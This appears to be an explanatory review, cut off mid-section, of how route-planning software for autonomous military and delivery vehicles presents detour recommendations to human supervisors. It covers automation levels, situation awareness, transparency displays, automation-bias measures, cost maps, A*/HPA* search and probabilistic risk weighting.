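# Presenting AI route recommendations to human supervisors of autonomous vehicles under threat and uncertainty

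## The task of supervising a machine that plans routes

In route recommendation for autonomous vehicles, software called the planner proposes where unmanned trucks, ground robots or drones should travel. A human supervisor, called an "operator" in many studies, accepts, changes or rejects the route. Most of the research concerns military convoys and scouting robots, but commercial delivery raises a similar problem. In both settings, the planner works from reports that may be old, incomplete or wrong, and the supervisor has to judge its advice from what the display shows, usually while doing something else.

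For example, a supervisor may ride in a crewed vehicle that is crossing a town with an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone, on a route that someone planned before they left. An icon for a suspected bomb appears on the map ahead, and the AI planner proposes a detour. The supervisor has 15 seconds to acknowledge the proposal. The supervisor must also watch four camera windows showing the convoy's surroundings and click on any hostile figure. Meanwhile, headquarters keeps sending text messages. Some concern other units, but one may have reported minutes earlier that the bomb was gone, which would make the detour unnecessary.

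Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, simulated this kind of decision. Icons stood for threats, fog and traffic jams, and a message from the planner or headquarters arrived about every 30 seconds. The planner was RoboLeader, a program US Army researchers had developed to manage teams of robots. In each half-hour mission it proposed six detours, two of them wrong. Headquarters sent twelve updates, two of which contained the information that should have led the supervisor to refuse those detours. The task was easier than supervising a real convoy in one respect, because the simulation paused when the supervisor acknowledged a proposal and resumed only after the supervisor chose. Supervisors had to notice proposals quickly but were under little time pressure when considering them.

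### Who decides what

The standard description of how person and machine divide such work is a scale of ten levels. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which Wright and colleagues follow, the levels run roughly like this:

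1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The system offers a complete set of options.
3. The system narrows the options to a few.
4. The system suggests one.
5. The system carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The system gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The system acts, then informs the person.
8. The system acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The system acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
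10. The system decides everything and ignores the person.

Most of the route studies are at or near Level 5. The planner works out a detour, commonly by adding up the time and danger of each cell a route crosses on a grid called a cost map. It could send the vehicles along the detour at once, but does so only if the supervisor agrees. At Level 6, it would go ahead unless the supervisor vetoed the detour in time. In the convoy simulation, letting the 15 seconds run out would have kept the convoy on the original road, whereas a Level 6 system would have sent it down the detour.

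Refusing a recommendation can also mean different things at the same level. In the convoy task, it means carrying on as before. In the task that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, it means choosing a specific alternative. Their planner compares two uncrewed vehicles, each with its own path on the map, on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, then recommends one for a search mission. Participants had 25 seconds to choose Plan A, the recommended one, or Plan B, and failing to answer counted as a wrong answer. The planner's errors came from overlooking something on the map, such as rain on a vehicle's path, or miscalculating its effect, so a careful participant could catch them by checking its calculations against the map. In the convoy task, the decisive fact came from headquarters, and the supervisor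 had to remember it or find it in the message window to judge the planner's proposal.

A single rating from one to ten doesn't show which parts of the work a machine does. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore also split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a machine can do much of one stage and little of another. Convoy-planning software at Level 5 for choosing an action may also have done nearly all of the analysis, so a supervisor can end up approving a route without understanding the reasons for it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the US Army's research laboratory, describe the idea of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates over autonomous weapons. It holds that a person who presses a button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise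 acceptable control. Madison and colleagues extend this concern to software that recommends military plans. Level 5 guarantees that a person approves the plan, but whether they have grounds for approving it depends on what they know at the time.

### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Researchers usually describe what the supervisor knows as situation awareness, a term that Mica Endsley defined in 1988 and developed into a model in 1995. It has three levels (unrelated to the ten levels of automation), and each builds on the one before:

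- Level 1 is perceiving what is around. The supervisor sees the bomb icon and reads the message that the bomb is gone.
- Level 2 is understanding what it means. The supervisor realises that icon and message concern the same stretch of road, which is therefore safe.
- Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. The supervisor expects the convoy to pass along the original road without trouble.

A supervisor can know both facts at Level 1 and still accept the needless detour because they never connect them. To find out which levels participants had reached, Wright and colleagues asked them 18 questions in each mission, six per level, in the form of requests for information from headquarters. The questions covered what the participant had seen, the reasons behind a choice, and what would happen to the convoy later.

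Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned Endsley's levels into a specification for displays. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, sorts what a display can reveal about a planner into its plans and goals, its reasons, and the outcomes it expects. For the suspected bomb, the display might carry lines such as these, which are invented:

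| Part of the model | What it covers | Sample display line |
|---|---|---|
| SAT level 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Proposed: leave main road at checkpoint 4, rejoin at checkpoint 6." |
| SAT level 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Reason: suspected bomb on main road, 600 m past checkpoint 4." |
| SAT level 3 | Projected outcomes | "Expected: arrival 14 minutes late. No known threat on detour." |
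| Uncertainty | Doubt about the projection | "Delay could be 10 to 25 minutes. Traffic on detour unknown." |

The SAT levels broadly correspond to Endsley's levels of awareness, but they are separate kinds of information rather than stages that build on one another, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that a supervisor short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

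*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an updated account of the model, puts uncertainty within level 3, since any projection rests on things that nobody knows exactly. Yet the same paper describes an experiment with a supply-carrying robot in which one display had all three levels and another added uncertainty, drawn as auras around the icons. So "level 3" in one study may include uncertainty cues that another study treats as an extra. Studies also combine the levels differently. Wright and colleagues focused on reasons alone. Tatasciore and colleagues compared a display close to level 1 with one that combined all three, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the projections.

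Transparency in this sense is a property of the display, though some earlier writers used the word for the understanding a person gains from it. A supervisor who is looking at the cameras may miss the reasons for a recommendation even when the display shows all of them, so experimenters who vary transparency still have to measure situation awareness separately.

### Errors, trust and workload

A yes-or-no answer to a recommendation has four possible outcomes. The supervisor is correct to accept good advice or reject bad advice. Accepting bad advice is an incorrect acceptance, and rejecting good advice is an incorrect rejection. The older human-factors terms for these errors are misuse and disuse. Research on AI advice in general, including *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance.

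Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It is usually measured by counting incorrect acceptances. Wright and colleagues ran two experiments with the convoy task, and in each one a participant could make up to six over three missions. The measure is imperfect because a person who checks carefully but reasons badly makes the same error as one who never checks. Wright and colleagues therefore also recorded how long people took, because they considered a quick incorrect acceptance a sign of complacency. They interpreted incorrect rejections, of which there could be up to twelve, as signs of low trust or poor situation awareness, but the count does not distinguish between the two.

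Trust is an attitude, and it only partly determines whether supervisors accept a planner's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the risk involved and the supervisor's own skill at the task also affect acceptance. Experimenters measure trust by questionnaire, asking for agreement with statements such as "I can trust the RoboLeader system". They hope to see trust calibration, in which the supervisor's trust matches the planner's reliability, rather than simply more trust. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a display that exposes an unreliable planner should lower it.

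Useful calibration means knowing when the planner is likely to be wrong, not just how often. Over three missions the convoy planner makes 18 proposals, of which 12 are good. A supervisor who accepted 12 of them at random would match the planner's success rate, but would on average accept eight good detours and four bad ones.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and every line added to a display might increase it. Chen and colleagues expected extra reading to take effort, but also expected supervisors to save some effort when the software made projections they would otherwise have to work out. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index. People rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, then compare them in pairs to show which mattered most. Because the questionnaire comes at the end, some experimenters ask for a single rating after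 every decision or track people's eyes. Pupils widen with effort, but they also respond to light, and long fixations on one spot can mean either deep thought or daydreaming. Performance on a second task, such as watching camera feeds for hostile figures, also indicates workload, because an overloaded supervisor will tend to miss more of them.

### Telling good advice from bad, and leaning towards yes

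Suppose researchers test four displays, each with 100 recommendations, 75 good and 25 bad. The counts below are invented, but Tatasciore and colleagues used the same split in each block of trials.

| Display | Good advice accepted (of 75) | Bad advice accepted (of 25) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 69 | 10 | 84 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
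| C | 69 | 14 | 80 | 1.25 | −0.78 |
| D | 69 | 2 | 92 | 2.81 | 0.00 |

Supervisors using display B get a higher total score than those using A, but they are no better at spotting bad advice. They accept more recommendations of both kinds, and because most of the advice is good, their total rises even though incorrect acceptances double. A supervisor who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 75. Only display D helps supervisors tell good advice from bad. Displays A and C produce the same total but very different errors, the pattern studied in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026).

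The last two columns pull the two things apart. They come from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of good advice that the supervisor accepts and F the share of bad advice accepted, and let z convert each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Then:

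d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, sensitivity, measures how well the supervisor tells good advice from bad. Zero means not at all. The second measures the lean: negative values mean a tendency to accept, positive values a tendency to refuse. For display A, H is 60/75 and F is 5/25, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 and a c of zero. (Shares of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so analysts nudge them slightly inwards.)

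A lean towards yes is not always a fault. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, worked out when it pays, for choices between two options. Let p be the chance that the person judging alone is right and q the chance that the machine is right, assume that their mistakes are independent, and assume that people never change their minds when the machine agrees with them. The chance of a correct final decision is then:

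pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The first term covers cases where the supervisor and the planner are both right. The second covers cases where only the supervisor is right and holds firm, and the third covers cases where only the planner is right and the supervisor gives way. H and F here apply only to disagreements. Suppose the supervisor would be right 60 percent of the time working alone and the planner is right 75 percent of the time. Only the planner is right in 0.40 × 0.75, or 30 percent of cases, and only the supervisor is right in 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 percent. A supervisor who cannot tell these cases apart does better to give way. If the two are equally skilled, these shares are equal and there is no reason to lean either way. If the supervisor is the better judge, leaning towards accepting the planner's route does harm.

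This scoring treats all mistakes as equally bad, although some are worse than others on a road with bombs. In the first of the two convoy experiments, Wright and colleagues told participants that the detour was always at least as safe as the original road. Wrongly accepting a detour meant an unnecessary diversion, while wrongly rejecting one meant driving towards a real hazard. A cautious supervisor might reasonably have leaned towards accepting, and the scoring would have recorded that caution as automation bias.

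## How a planner turns threat reports into a recommended route

Someone has to put a needless detour and a drive past a bomb into the same units before a planner can weigh one against the other. Most planners do this with a cost map, which gives each cell a single number combining everything that makes the cell undesirable to cross. The supervisor usually sees only the resulting route, drawn as a line on a map.

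### Building the cost map

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes a proof-of-concept route planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, built for crews who would direct robotic combat vehicles. A crew member picks a destination and the criteria that matter, and the software plans the route. The planner was run in a simulated environment where the positions of all the threats were known.

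The map has 967 by 967 cells, each 3 metres across, so it covers a square a little under 3 kilometres on a side. Each cell has a number in each of three layers. The first, the mobility layer, records whether a vehicle can drive there. The researchers filled it in by placing a simulated laser scanner in every cell and checking for obstacles within 3 metres. A clear cell gets a penalty of 1 and a blocked cell gets an infinite penalty. The second layer holds ten electromagnetic threats, such as jammers that could weaken the vehicle's radio link, and the third holds fifteen kinetic threats, such as suspected roadside bombs.

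If a threat occupied only one cell, the planner would swerve 3 metres around it and carry on. The prototype therefore smooths each threat layer with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, so that the cost is highest at the threat and fades with distance. It smooths the mobility layer too, which keeps routes away from walls. At a distance d from a threat, the smoothed cost is:

cost = peak × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

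Here σ sets how far the threat spreads. If the peak is 20 and σ is 15 metres (both figures are invented), the threat adds 20 at its centre, 12.1 at 15 metres away, 2.7 at 30 metres and almost nothing at 45 metres.

Finally, the planner adds up the layers for the criteria the crew member has chosen. A clear cell 15 metres from this bomb scores 1 + 12.1, about as much as 13 clear cells elsewhere. A straight road over the bomb adds about 250 to the route's score, while a parallel track 30 metres to the side adds about 34. The planner will therefore choose the track even if it makes the route up to 650 metres longer. That distance follows from the peak of 20, and nobody chose it. Similarly, the relative size of the peaks in the two threat layers determines how much jamming is as bad as one bomb. Perelman and colleagues say that later versions should base these values on real weapon effects and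 the vehicle's capabilities. They also want operators to be able to see and change the weight of each factor.

### Searching for the cheapest route

The map has about 935,000 cells, far too many for software to compare every possible route. Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, works outwards from the start, always extending the cheapest partial route, until one reaches the destination. It finds the best route but wastes effort exploring in every direction. A* (pronounced "A-star") cuts the waste by ranking each partial route on

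f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. As long as h never overestimates, A* also finds the cheapest route. On the prototype's map, where a clear cell costs 1, the straight-line distance in cells is a safe estimate. Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, cite a comparison on a small maze in which both methods found the same 38-step path, but A* examined 323 positions and Dijkstra's algorithm 738. (On a maze that small, A* was no quicker.) The saving shrinks where threats are dense, because a straight-line estimate takes no account of them.

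The prototype uses a hierarchical form, HPA*, which Botea, Müller and Schaeffer developed for computer games in *Near Optimal Hierarchical Path-Finding*. They compare it to planning a drive from Los Angeles to Toronto, where a driver finds a way out of one city, a chain of highways, and a way into the other, rather than planning the whole trip street by street. HPA* divides the map into square blocks of cells. In advance, it finds the openings between neighbouring blocks and stores the cost of the best crossing between each pair of openings in a block. When someone asks for a route, it searches this much smaller network and then fills in the details. On a sample map of 40 by 40 cells, the network had 68 points, compared with 1,463 in the full map.

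Botea and colleagues found HPA* up to ten times faster than a highly optimised A*, with routes within 1 percent of the best possible length after smoothing. HPA* can miss a short cut, such as one through a city that the highway goes around. When something changes, such as a bridge being blown up, the software recalculates only the affected blocks. A new threat report therefore takes little computation if it touches few blocks, but a new choice of criteria takes more because it changes the stored crossings everywhere.

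### Risk as a probability

A cost of 20 has no meaning outside the map that uses it. A planner can instead give each segment of a route a probability p that the vehicle is lost there. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, do this for survey missions, with a probability of failure in every cell. If losses on different segments are independent, the chance of getting through is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

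P(survive) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Dijkstra's algorithm and A* add costs up and cannot use a product directly. Logarithms solve the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

−ln P(survive) = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − ln(1 − p₃) − …

The minus sign makes every term positive, so a smaller total means a safer route. Adding the probabilities directly gives nearly the right answer when they are small. Two segments with loss probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 have a true combined loss probability of 0.0494, close to the sum of 0.05. But for two segments at 0.5 each, the sum would make loss certain, when the vehicle has a one in four chance of surviving. A segment where loss is certain has an infinite cost, as a wall does.

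The planner can now put time and risk into one total:

route cost = time + w × Σ −ln(1 − p)

The weight w is the time one would give up per unit of risk. For small probabilities, a weight of 1,000 minutes means accepting about 10 extra minutes of driving to lower the chance of loss by one percentage point. Consider two routes, with the loss probability given for each as a whole:

| Route | Time (min) | Loss probability | −ln(1 − p) | Risk cost at w = 1,000 | Total cost |
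|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.04 | 0.0408 | 40.8 | 80.8 |
| B | 55 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 10.1 | 65.1 |

The planner recommends Route B. It takes 15 minutes longer, but the reduction in risk is worth about 31 minutes at this weight.

The mathematics does not determine the value of w. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, uses a similar weight to discourage planners from sending too much traffic over one link. The weight has to be large enough to change the plan without sacrificing too much efficiency. The tutorial recommends starting with a value larger than the longest route in the network, then inspecting the result.

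Civilian regulators have sometimes written this trade-off into law. *Federal standards*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits when a state may divert hazardous cargo from its current road. The state may do so if the current road carries at least 50 percent more risk to the public than the detour. If the current road is riskier by a smaller margin, the detour may add no more than 25 miles or 25 percent to the affected part of the trip, whichever is shorter. This rule compares the ratio of the risks, while the weighted formula uses the difference between them. If both loss probabilities in the example were a thousand times smaller, Route A would still be four times as risky as Route B, enough to satisfy the 50 percent test, but the formula would value the difference at about two seconds and recommend A.

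### Capping risk or time instead

A commander who cannot decide how to weight risk against time may still be able to set a limit on one of them. The planner can then choose the fastest route within a risk limit, or the least risky route that meets a deadline. If the limit on loss is 0.03, Route A exceeds it and the planner recommends Route B. If the limit is 0.05, both routes qualify and the planner recommends A because it is faster.

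Planners that use limits can also choose routes that a weighted total never would. For example, a Route C that takes 50 minutes with a loss probability of 0.022 would be safer than A and faster than B, and a reasonable person might well prefer it. But no value of w gives C the lowest total, because A has the lowest when w is below about 490 minutes and B has the lowest when w is above that. A planner would choose C if it looked for the fastest route within a loss limit of 0.03, or for the safest route that takes no more than 52 minutes. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes the same limitation of weighted totals in robot planning, and *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) describes it for city routes that trade travel time against exposure to polluted air.

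Soares and Grilo's planner for military ground vehicles, ARGUS, offers all three approaches. They tried it on a map of a 30-square-kilometre Portuguese Army training area, for a formation 300 metres wide:

| Instruction to the planner | Distance (km) | Time (min:s) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 4.45 | 19:44 | 0.00% |
| Safest route | 13.17 | 132:41 | 36.27% |
| Fastest, with no cell's risk above 0.50 | 6.62 | 24:03 | 0.04% |
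| Fastest, with no cell's risk above 0.15 | 13.17 | 132:41 | 36.27% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 6.62 | 29:59 | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 8.64 | 39:59 | 12.06% |

Ten more minutes raised the chance of survival about fivefold. The caps in the third and fourth rows apply to each cell separately, so they do little to control the risk of the whole route. A route through a hundred cells, each with a 1 percent risk, leaves only a 37 percent chance of getting through. Lowering the cap from 0.50 to 0.15 made the trip more than five times as long, which the commander could not have told from the cap alone. Gaiewski and colleagues also note that too strict a tolerance may leave no solution.

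The survival figures are more useful for comparing routes than for forecasting survival. ARGUS treats each 25-metre cell as an independent chance of losing the vehicle. If the cells were half as wide and the risk in each stayed the same, the safest route would cross twice as many cells, and its estimated chance of survival would fall from 36 percent to about 13 percent even though the actual threat was the same.

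To apply a cap to each cell, the software deletes the cells that exceed it and runs an ordinary search on the rest. A time limit is harder to apply because the safest way to reach a given cell may take so long that the vehicle can't finish before the limit. The planner therefore has to remember several ways of reaching each cell, some faster and some safer. Soares and Grilo group these partial routes by arrival time, keep the safest in each group, and discard any that can no longer reach the destination in time. Their method found the best possible route in 25 of 26 tests, and in the other test its route was 0.0025 percent worse. It took between 1 and 22 seconds when the start and destination were furthest apart.

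### When the threat estimates are themselves uncertain

So far each p has been a known number. Gaiewski and colleagues assume that an accurate map of failure probabilities exists, but say that the literature on producing one for contested areas is limited. Their example uses a synthetic map. Real planners have reports that a threat may be present somewhere in an area.

ARGUS assigns a probability to each cell where a threat might be, then averages the danger over those positions. Suppose a sensor post is equally likely to be on either of two hills. From the first, it would spot a vehicle in a certain cell with probability 0.8, and from the second, it could not see that cell at all. The planner gives the cell a detection probability of 0.4. If a second, independent threat has a 0.1 probability of detecting the vehicle there, the combined probability is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9), or 0.46. ARGUS multiplies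 this by a factor for how serious detection would be in that cell, then scores the formation by the worst cell within its width.

Averaging causes a problem when a route crosses several cells that the same post could watch. If the post is on the first hill, every cell in its view is dangerous, and if it is on the second, none of them is. The risks in these cells are therefore linked, but the logarithmic formula treats them as independent. *Sequential Path Planning with a Multi-Vehicle Team Through Uncertain Risk Regions* (Wolek, Maity and colleagues, 2026) proved that this simplification can only make a route look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a threat has an even chance of existing and, if real, would disable a vehicle with probability 0.2 in each of five cells. The true chance of survival is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 66 percent, but treating the cells as independent gives 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.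 A planner that makes this error will too readily avoid a long stretch of road under one doubtful threat.

Independence can also fail between vehicles. Gaiewski and colleagues point out that if several vehicles take the same best route one after another, an adversary can prepare for them. Their software therefore looks for routes that differ.

Wolek and colleagues also show how a planner can learn from vehicles that have gone ahead. If g is the probability that a threat is present and q the probability that it would disable a vehicle in range, then after one vehicle crosses a cell unharmed the new probability is:

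g′ = (1 − q)g / (1 − qg)

If there is a 50 percent chance that a threat exists, one safe crossing lowers that probability (g) to about 5 percent if the threat succeeds 95 percent of the time (q = 0.95), but only to 44 percent if it succeeds 20 percent of the time (q = 0.2). The fact that the last truck got through is therefore only weak evidence against a threat that often misses. In a simulation of the method with eight hidden danger areas, twelve vehicles were lost before the thirteenth reached the goal, so the method suits cheap drones rather than supply trucks.

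Other planners add a safety margin for uncertainty. In *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026), the planner enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the uncertainty about its edge. It calculates the margin using conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. If the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the designer considers the worst 5 percent of cases, the margin is about 21 metres. *RCSP* (2026) applies the same measure to possible futures that the software samples. One road might have an exposure of 4 in every sampled future, while another has an exposure of 0 in 95 futures out of 100 and 80 in the other five. Both roads average 4, but the averages of their worst 5 percent are 4 and 80. Planning for the single worst case is more cautious still. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based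 Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) reports that a planner of this kind tends to overestimate risk and behave too cautiously if it never narrows its set of possible threats as evidence arrives.

A planner can also account for threats that nobody has reported. *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (2026) compares three planners for a ground vehicle. The first avoids a threat's estimated position, the second avoids the whole region where the threat probably lies, and the third also counts threats that nobody has detected yet. The simulation made these undetected threats much more common in one half of the area. The third planner's route had the lowest threat probability but required slightly more control effort. A clear area on a cost map may mean that scouts found nothing there or that nobody has looked.

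### What a single line conceals

Suppose a fourth road takes 52 minutes with a loss probability of 0.013. At the same weight its total is 65.1, the same as Route B's to one decimal place. The planner still draws B, which is better by about two seconds, and the line looks the same as it would if B were better by an hour. That margin is smaller than HPA*'s tolerance of 1 percent and smaller than the error in almost any estimate of loss. A supervisor who knew of the tie could choose on other grounds, such as which road has better places to turn around. Such ties may be common. Perelman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people and software planning routes together generally settled on two to six types of solution, each of which could be reasonable depending on how the criteria were weighed.

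The line doesn't show the weight either. If the weight were 400 minutes instead of 1,000, the planner would recommend Route A from the same threat reports. A supervisor who rejects B may have spotted an error in the reports, or may care more about arriving on time than whoever set the weight. The weight is even harder to find in the prototype, because it is built into the heights of the smoothed threats.

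Reports of different quality can also produce the same loss probability. Route A's 0.04 might come from a confirmed threat that succeeds one time in 25, or from an unconfirmed threat that probably isn't there but would almost certainly succeed if it were. Only the second is worth checking. *Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption* (2025) models the choice of whether to check by giving each reported obstacle a probability of being real and a fixed time needed to verify it. For example, A's whole risk might come from one report with an even chance of being true, which a drone can check in 5 minutes. Half the time the road is clear and the vehicle takes A at a cost of 40. Otherwise it takes B at 65.1. The expected cost, including the check, is about 57.5, which is lower than the cost of going straight to B, but a planner that can only output routes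 cannot recommend sending the drone.

A cell's cost also doesn't show how old the reports behind it are. Unless the designer gives reports less weight as they age, a sighting from last night adds as much to the cost as one from a minute ago. Even after engineers clear a bomb, it still adds its full cost, and the planner keeps recommending the detour until someone deletes the bomb from the map.

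## Displaying a planned route and comparing it with alternatives

A route drawn as a line on a map leaves out a good deal, and some interfaces have not shown even the route. The original version of the Warfighter Machine Interface, the software that US Army crews would use to control robotic combat vehicles, drew only a line connecting the vehicle to its destination, and the vehicle found its own way there. In a town, the crew could not tell whether the vehicle would try to squeeze through the alleys or drive around the town altogether.

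In their 2020 note, Perelman and colleagues describe two additions to this interface. The Transparent Route Planner draws the full path, and the Comparator Display plots several routes against criteria such as fuel, radio signal and bomb avoidance. Perelman and colleagues write in a companion note that the project aimed to improve crews' understanding of the vehicles by at least 25 percent. The path display was meant to help crews understand what a vehicle is doing and intends to do, and the comparison was meant to help them understand its goals and reasoning.

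### Drawing the full path

The Transparent Route Planner is the display for the prototype planner described above. It shows every turn of the route the software finds.

Ten civilian employees of the laboratory tested the new route display at a desktop computer. In each of 25 trials, they saw a route, alternately in the old form and the new one, and then drew the path they expected the vehicle to take, one segment per click. The software joined each drawing to the vehicle's real path to make a closed shape, whose area was the error. Perelman, Mueller and Schaefer (2017), in *Evaluating path planning in human-robot teams*, suggest that the same measure could show how well vehicles keep to a formation or a planned path.

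The average error fell from 6,866 grid cells with the old display to 1,195 with the new one. With cells 3 metres across, the first figure is the area between two parallel streets 620 metres long and about 100 metres apart, and the second is the area if those streets were only 17 metres apart. Perelman and colleagues call this a 319 percent improvement, but calculated from the two averages, error fell by 83 percent.

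The size of the reduction in error is not surprising, because participants using the new display only had to copy the path it showed, while those using the old display had to guess. The researchers say the remaining error reflects how accurately people draw. The test shows that people could learn little from the original line about where the vehicle would go. It does not show whether seeing the full path helps people make better decisions about it, since nobody had to accept or reject a route.

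The path on the screen was also always the path the vehicle would drive, which may not hold in the field. The project's simulated terrain can include rubble, craters and parked vehicles that are missing from the crew's planning map, which reflects earlier reconnaissance. A vehicle that meets one of these obstacles has to leave the displayed path, and a supervisor who has learned to rely on that path may be slower to notice the deviation.

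*Investigating the Usefulness of Soldier Aids for Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Evans, Hill and Pomranky, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to real supervision. Eight soldiers managed a self-driving robot through 16 simulated missions while looking for roadside bombs. Three aids, switched on in various combinations, showed the robot's planned path, the obstacles it had detected and an alert when it changed its route. With the aids, the soldiers took over the driving less often, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they could better predict what the robot would do. They were no better at finding bombs, even if the aids freed some of their attention.

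### From pie charts to shared columns

To judge whether another route would be better than the one shown, a supervisor needs a display that puts unlike quantities, such as time, fuel and danger, side by side. The Comparator Display drew on several years of work on how to do this.

In *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2015) had 12 people read how a plan was doing on each of several criteria and how much each criterion mattered. They were faster with a bar chart than with a pie chart, and preferred it. A related Air Force design, which Perelman and colleagues cite as a model, converts every criterion to a scale from 0 to 100. It gives each criterion a column, in order of priority, and marks every plan on every column. People compared plans on a particular criterion faster with this design than with a chart or matrix.

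*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how the columns came to be used in experiments on defending a coastal base with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each trial, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a slightly worse alternative. In three out of eight trials, Plan B was actually better because of information the software did not have, such as a report on weather or road conditions.

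In the first of the two experiments, each plan had its own pie chart of the factors behind it, one above the other, so participants had to compare them slice by slice. In the second, each criterion had a column showing both plans as circles, with a higher circle meaning a better result. The most important criterion had the leftmost and widest column, and a hollow circle marked an uncertain estimate. A supervisor could quickly see where one plan beat the other and whether that criterion mattered much. It is unknown how much the columns improved decisions, because the researchers also changed the map, the text and the combinations of information they tested.

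### The Comparator Display

The Comparator Display keeps the columns and lets a crew member request routes by listing the criteria the planner should consider (in the 2020 version, this meant editing a script). The software saves each resulting route with its criteria, so it can display several at once. It then scores every route on every criterion, including those not used to plan it.

That last feature is the most useful one. In an example from Perelman and colleagues, the crew asks for three routes: one that saves fuel, one that protects the radio signal and one that avoids possible bombs. All three use about the same amount of fuel. The second and third have about equally good signal, but the third is much better at avoiding bombs. A crew that had asked only for good signal would have received the second route and never learned that it could have a safer one with almost no extra fuel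 or loss of signal.

Planning one route per criterion, however, tends to produce extremes, and the supervisor can compare only the routes that someone requested. In the earlier example of routes that trade time against risk, Route A was the fastest, Route B the safest, and Route C a compromise. A crew that asked for the fastest and the safest routes would see A and B on the plot, but not C.

In the laboratory's test, the same ten employees saw a map of jammers and possible bombs with a single route drawn on it, and had to work out what the planner had taken into account: ease of movement, jammers, bombs or all threats. Guessing would give 25 percent correct. They answered 44 of these questions without the Comparator Display and then the same 44 with it. Nine of the ten did better the second time, with an average improvement of 15.89 percent. The test did not involve choosing between routes.

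That figure appears to be relative to each person's starting score. The largest individual improvement was 43.49 percent, which can't be a difference in percentage points because it would equal a little over 19 of the 44 questions, not a whole number. It does match the relative gain of someone who rose from 23 correct answers (52.27 percent) to 33 (75 percent). On this reading, the average gain would take a person from 26 correct answers to about 30. The average gain is also below the project's 25 percent target.

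Practice may account for part of even this gain. Everyone worked without the display first, so they had already thought about each of the 44 maps when it appeared. The researchers shuffled the questions within each half but did not vary the order of the halves. To reduce this effect, they could have started half the participants with the display or shown each participant different maps in the two halves.

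The gain also looks modest given how much the display revealed. If only the mark for bomb avoidance was high, the planner had probably been avoiding bombs. Participants said the scale was hard to understand. It compared each route with the shortest one, which did not appear on the screen. The researchers therefore replaced the scale, so the version they now describe differs from the one they tested.

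### How the scores are calculated

The new scale compares each route with the best of the routes on display. For one criterion, let x be a route's total cost, added up over the cells it crosses, and let min(x) be the lowest total among the routes. The score is:

f(x) = (2 − x / min(x)) + |min(2 − x / min(x))|

The first part gives a score of 1 to the lowest-cost route and lowers the others' scores in proportion to their extra cost. The second part adds the absolute value of the lowest resulting score to every route's score, which keeps all the scores at zero or above.

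Suppose the bomb exposure of Route P is 10 and that of Route Q is 15. The first part gives 1 for P and 0.5 for Q. The lowest is 0.5, so adding it gives scores of 1.5 and 1.0. Now the crew asks for another route, R, and it turns out badly, with an exposure of 40. The first part gives R a result of 2 − 4, or −2, so every route gains 2:

| Route | Bomb exposure | Score with two routes | Score with three routes |
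|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Q | 15 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| R | 40 | – | 0.0 |

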